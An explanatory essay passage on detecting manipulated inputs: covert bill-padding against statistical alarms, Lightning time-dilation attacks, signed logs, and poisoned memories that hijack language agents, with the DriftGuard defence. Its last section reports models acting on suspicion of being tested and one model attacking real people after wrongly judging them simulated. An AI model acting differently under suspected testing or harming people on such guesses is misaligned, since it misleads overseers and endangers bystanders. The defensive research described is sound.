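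Suppose γ is 10,000 bills and the padding is 10 cents, so μ is 0.1. The operator sets h so that 200(eʰ − h − 1) = 10,000, which gives h ≈ 4.0. The delay is then 200(e⁻ʰ + h − 1), or about 605 bills. The table gives the results for other amounts.

| Padding per bill | μ | Mean detection delay | Total overcharge before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 15 bills | $15 |
| 10 cents | 0.1 | 605 bills | $61 |
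| 3.3 cents | 0.033 | 2,330 bills | $77 |
| 1 cent | 0.01 | 5,640 bills | $56 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.001 | 9,370 bills | $9 |

The company gains most by padding each bill by about 3.3 cents. At one bill a day, the alarm then takes more than six years on average to go off.

The damage peaks where the padding begins to stand out from the noise. Over γ bills, a shift of μ adds μγ to the total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √γ. The two are equal when μ is 1/√γ, or 0.01 in this example. If the shift is much smaller than that, the alarm comes about as late as a false alarm would, after roughly γ bills. The delay can hardly get any longer, so more padding brings in more money. If the shift is much larger, the delay is about

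(2/μ²) × log(γμ²)

and it falls faster than the padding rises, so more padding brings in less.

According to the two formulas, the damage is greatest at a shift of about 3.3/√γ, where it is about 0.77√γ standard deviations. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore allows ten times as much damage. If the padding were fixed at one dollar, the damage would rise only from 15 dollars to 24. An operator who plans for a change of fixed size will therefore underestimate how much damage a strict threshold allows from someone who adapts to it.

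Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ. An alarm is then little evidence of an attack. With 1 cent of padding, the alarm comes after 5,640 bills on average, compared with γ = 10,000 when nothing is wrong. The standard approximation for the delay, log γ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives 184,000 bills, which is wrong here because noise would trigger the alarm long before then.

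These formulas apply to a continuous signal with random noise. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to readings taken at discrete times, where no such exact formulas exist. In the limit of large γ, an attacker can again make the delay grow in proportion to γ instead of log γ. The results cover attackers who change the average or the spread of normally distributed readings, or the average of exponentially distributed ones.

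The model rests on several assumptions that may not hold in practice. The detector is set using the exact size of the shift, and a real operator who had to guess it would do worse. The attacker shifts every reading by the same amount, and noise is independent from one reading to the next. Harm grows in proportion to the shift and stops at the first alarm. In practice, an alarm stops the harm only if someone investigates properly, and a clerk who just glances at the latest bill won't notice a difference of 3.3 cents.

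Independent checks can limit the loss even if no alarm is raised. If the operator compared the bills with the truck's own fuel records every 500 days, the 3.3-cent padding would cost at most 17 dollars between checks. A company that knew the schedule could pad the bills by more, so the operator would still need the statistical test.

### Late messages that are all genuine

Someone who chooses what an agent sees can do serious harm just by delaying information. Bitcoin records payments in blocks that take enormous amounts of computation to produce, so they are hard to forge. But an attacker who controls all the connections of a Bitcoin node, a computer that follows this record, can decide when each real block reaches it.

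*Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network* (Riard and Naumenko, 2020) shows how this could lead to theft. The Lightning Network lets two people exchange many payments privately and settle the final balance on the blockchain. If one of them submits an outdated balance, the other has a limited time to object, often 144 blocks, or about a day. A victim whose node is a day behind sees the fraud only after the deadline.

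The main Bitcoin software of the time tried to open an extra connection when no block had arrived for 30 minutes. Blocks arrive at random, on average every ten minutes, so even without an attack about 5% of gaps (e⁻³) last longer than 30 minutes, or about seven a day. An attacker who keeps delays below 30 minutes rarely triggers the check. In Riard and Naumenko's simulations, a node could fall 144 blocks behind in 36 hours, and the check interrupted the attack only about 7% of the time. Some of the other attacks they describe needed only about two hours.

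Shortening the delays to under 20 minutes raised the attack's failure rate to 22%. But a check that forced attackers to use such short delays would also raise an alarm at honest gaps of 20 minutes, which happen about 19 times a day. Some responses to these false alarms would also do harm. If the node closed its payment channels at every alarm, for instance, the channels would be too short-lived to be useful.

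Counting blocks over a longer period would work better than timing single gaps. In the 36-hour attack, the victim would receive about 72 blocks instead of the usual 216. The usual count varies by only about 15 by chance, so the shortfall would be obvious. But a lag of 14 blocks is little more than one standard deviation of a normal day's count. Some deadlines in the network were that short, so an attacker might beat them without making the count look suspicious.

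Block timestamps can also reveal a delay, because a block that arrives a day late has yesterday's date. But Riard and Naumenko note that Bitcoin enforces these times only loosely, so they are less useful for detecting short delays. The victim's dealings with others may provide further evidence, such as payments through its node starting to fail or announcements about blocks it hasn't seen yet. An attacker who controls only the blocks the victim receives can't easily prevent these signs.

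One honest connection is enough to reveal the delay, because the node can check for itself that a newer block is genuine. The attacker therefore has to control every connection. If a node picks C connections at random from N honest servers and M hostile ones, the chance that all are hostile is about

(M / (N + M))ᶜ

In 2020, some lightweight wallets chose eight connections from a pool of about 50 honest servers. An attacker who added 500 hostile servers to that pool would have had a 47% chance of isolating a new wallet. If the pool had contained 500 honest servers, the same attack would have had a 0.4% chance. Even a very slow satellite link can also be enough to reveal that a wallet's view is out of date, because block headers are short and show how far the record has advanced.

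The café agent could use the same principle with signed price lists. If the comparison service delays a list by 20 hours, any other customer can forward today's copy. The agent can check the rival's signature and the date itself, so it doesn't have to decide whether to trust that customer, as it would with an unsigned list.

A Lightning user who notices a delay still has to get an objection to the real network before the deadline, which is impossible through connections that the attacker controls. Riard and Naumenko therefore put more weight on preventing isolation and on watchtowers, which are separate computers that watch the blockchain for the user.

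### Finding what is missing

To detect an omission, the agent has to know what it should have received. Sequence numbers are a simple way to provide this information. If the rival numbers its signed price notices and the agent receives numbers 41 and 43, notice 42 is missing. The rival has to sign the number along with the notice, or the curator could renumber the notices to hide the gap.

A curator who withholds only the newest notices leaves no gap in the numbering. The rival can make this detectable by signing a statement at a fixed time each day, such as "the latest notice at noon on 9 June is number 43". If the statement doesn't arrive, or the agent has notices only up to 42, something is wrong.

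An agent that asks for only part of a catalog will see gaps even when nobody has removed anything. To let the agent check whether an entry is really absent, the publisher can sort the entries and sign each neighbouring pair. If a trade association signs a statement that Elm comes directly after Birch in its alphabetical list of suppliers, a comparison service couldn't falsely claim that Cedar is on the list. It also couldn't hide Cedar if the signed pair were Birch and Cedar.

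Sequence numbers also don't stop a publisher from sending different customers different versions of notice 43. Append-only logs make this easier to detect. The log's operator calculates a short fingerprint from all the entries, so removing or changing an old entry changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprints form a tree, the agent needs about 20 fingerprints to check that an entry is in a log of a million entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way.

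A dishonest operator could still keep two internally consistent logs and show one of them only to the café. The agent can detect this by comparing its latest fingerprint with the ones other observers received at the same point in the log. If a share s of observers has the same false version, the chance that k randomly chosen observers all have it is sᵏ. With half of the observers deceived, five comparisons miss the split about 3% of the time. If the café is the only target, one honest observer is enough. The agent has to reach these observers through a channel that the curator doesn't control, or the curator could change their answers.

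You can't find information in a log if nobody entered it. If the rival announces its discount only by phone, the agent will have no record of it, even though the log is complete.

Without the publisher's help, the agent can sometimes tell from the data it still receives that something has been left out. For example, if the comparison service starts to hide the cheapest 10% of quotes, a version of the stuck-value test can detect it. The test's score rises by log(1 / 0.9), or 0.105, for each ordinary quote and returns to zero when a low one appears. With a threshold of 9.2, it raises an alarm after 88 quotes in a row without a low one. The operator needs a baseline from before the omission began, and the test would be of little use if the service hid only one rival's price for cups.

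### Poisoned memories and retrieved records

A language agent may store a curator's text in its memory and keep using it long afterwards. Attackers can also place records in a collection that the agent searches. *DriftGuard* cites two earlier attacks, AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG, in which a few crafted records were enough to take control of agents that search such collections.

A harmful record doesn't always look unusual. In one example from *DriftGuard*, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One has odd wording and scores high on common measures of suspicion, but it is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses the address, leaks the customer's credentials and reports a successful booking.

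DriftGuard is trained on what each memory causes the agent to do:

1. It restores the agent to its state just before an action.
2. It lets the agent finish the task once with the original memories, and once after a language model has removed suspected harmful content from one of them.
3. It records whether the edit changed the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a rule violation or rescued a failed task.
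4. It repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result for each of these effects.
5. It trains a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the effects from the information available before the action.

When the agent is in use, DriftGuard runs only the trained model. If the highest of the four predicted probabilities passes a threshold, a language model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

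The researchers tested detection on three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. At a setting that flagged 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5, given examples to learn from, caught 40% to 56%. Harmful memories were rare, which makes false alarms a problem. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful, and DriftGuard would catch 23 of them but also flag 96 harmless ones.

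Rewriting a harmless memory is less disruptive than blocking a task, so the system can still work well despite many false alarms. The table shows results on Mem2ActBench, one of three benchmarks used to test the complete defence. The "auditor" is a language model that inspects the retrieved memories directly.

| Poisoned memory | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, auditor | Attack success, DriftGuard | Task success, no defence | Task success, DriftGuard |
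|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 47% | 18% | 5% | 48% | 77% |
| Forged records of past tasks | 48% | 20% | 4% | 38% | 75% |
| Text that acts only on certain topics | 77% | 14% | 3% | 12% | 56% |

On the other two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 20% to 36% of the time without a defence and about 5% to 6% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds to each task, while the auditor added 8.5 seconds.

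DriftGuard's detection accuracy fell without the history of what the agent had already done in the task, and fell further when that history was shuffled. The same note may be harmless in one task and dangerous in another, so screening notes only when the agent stores them would miss some of the danger.

The training changes one memory at a time, so it doesn't capture harm that arises only when several memories combine. The researchers also warn that the rewriting may not be safe in new domains or against new attacks.

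DriftGuard has a more basic limitation with curated divergence, because it predicts whether a memory will change what the agent does and doesn't compare the memory with the world. If the rival cut its price last week, a note that it charges 42 dollars is now false but contains no harmful instruction to remove. If the service hides the price cut completely, the agent has no memory of it for DriftGuard to score. The agent would still need a signed price list or another source to detect the change.

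### Agents that suspect a test

Safety testers also choose what an agent sees. They write the emails, fill the databases and control the tools, so an agent alert to staged inputs will suspect legitimate tests too. Its good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Some models already act on such suspicions. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to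 be weakening.

An agent can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

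Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and act as if the consequences may be real. The café agent can follow that rule and still report a suspicious price. It should hold the order and ask the manager to phone the rival, but it shouldn't spend the café's money more freely because it suspects the shop is fake.
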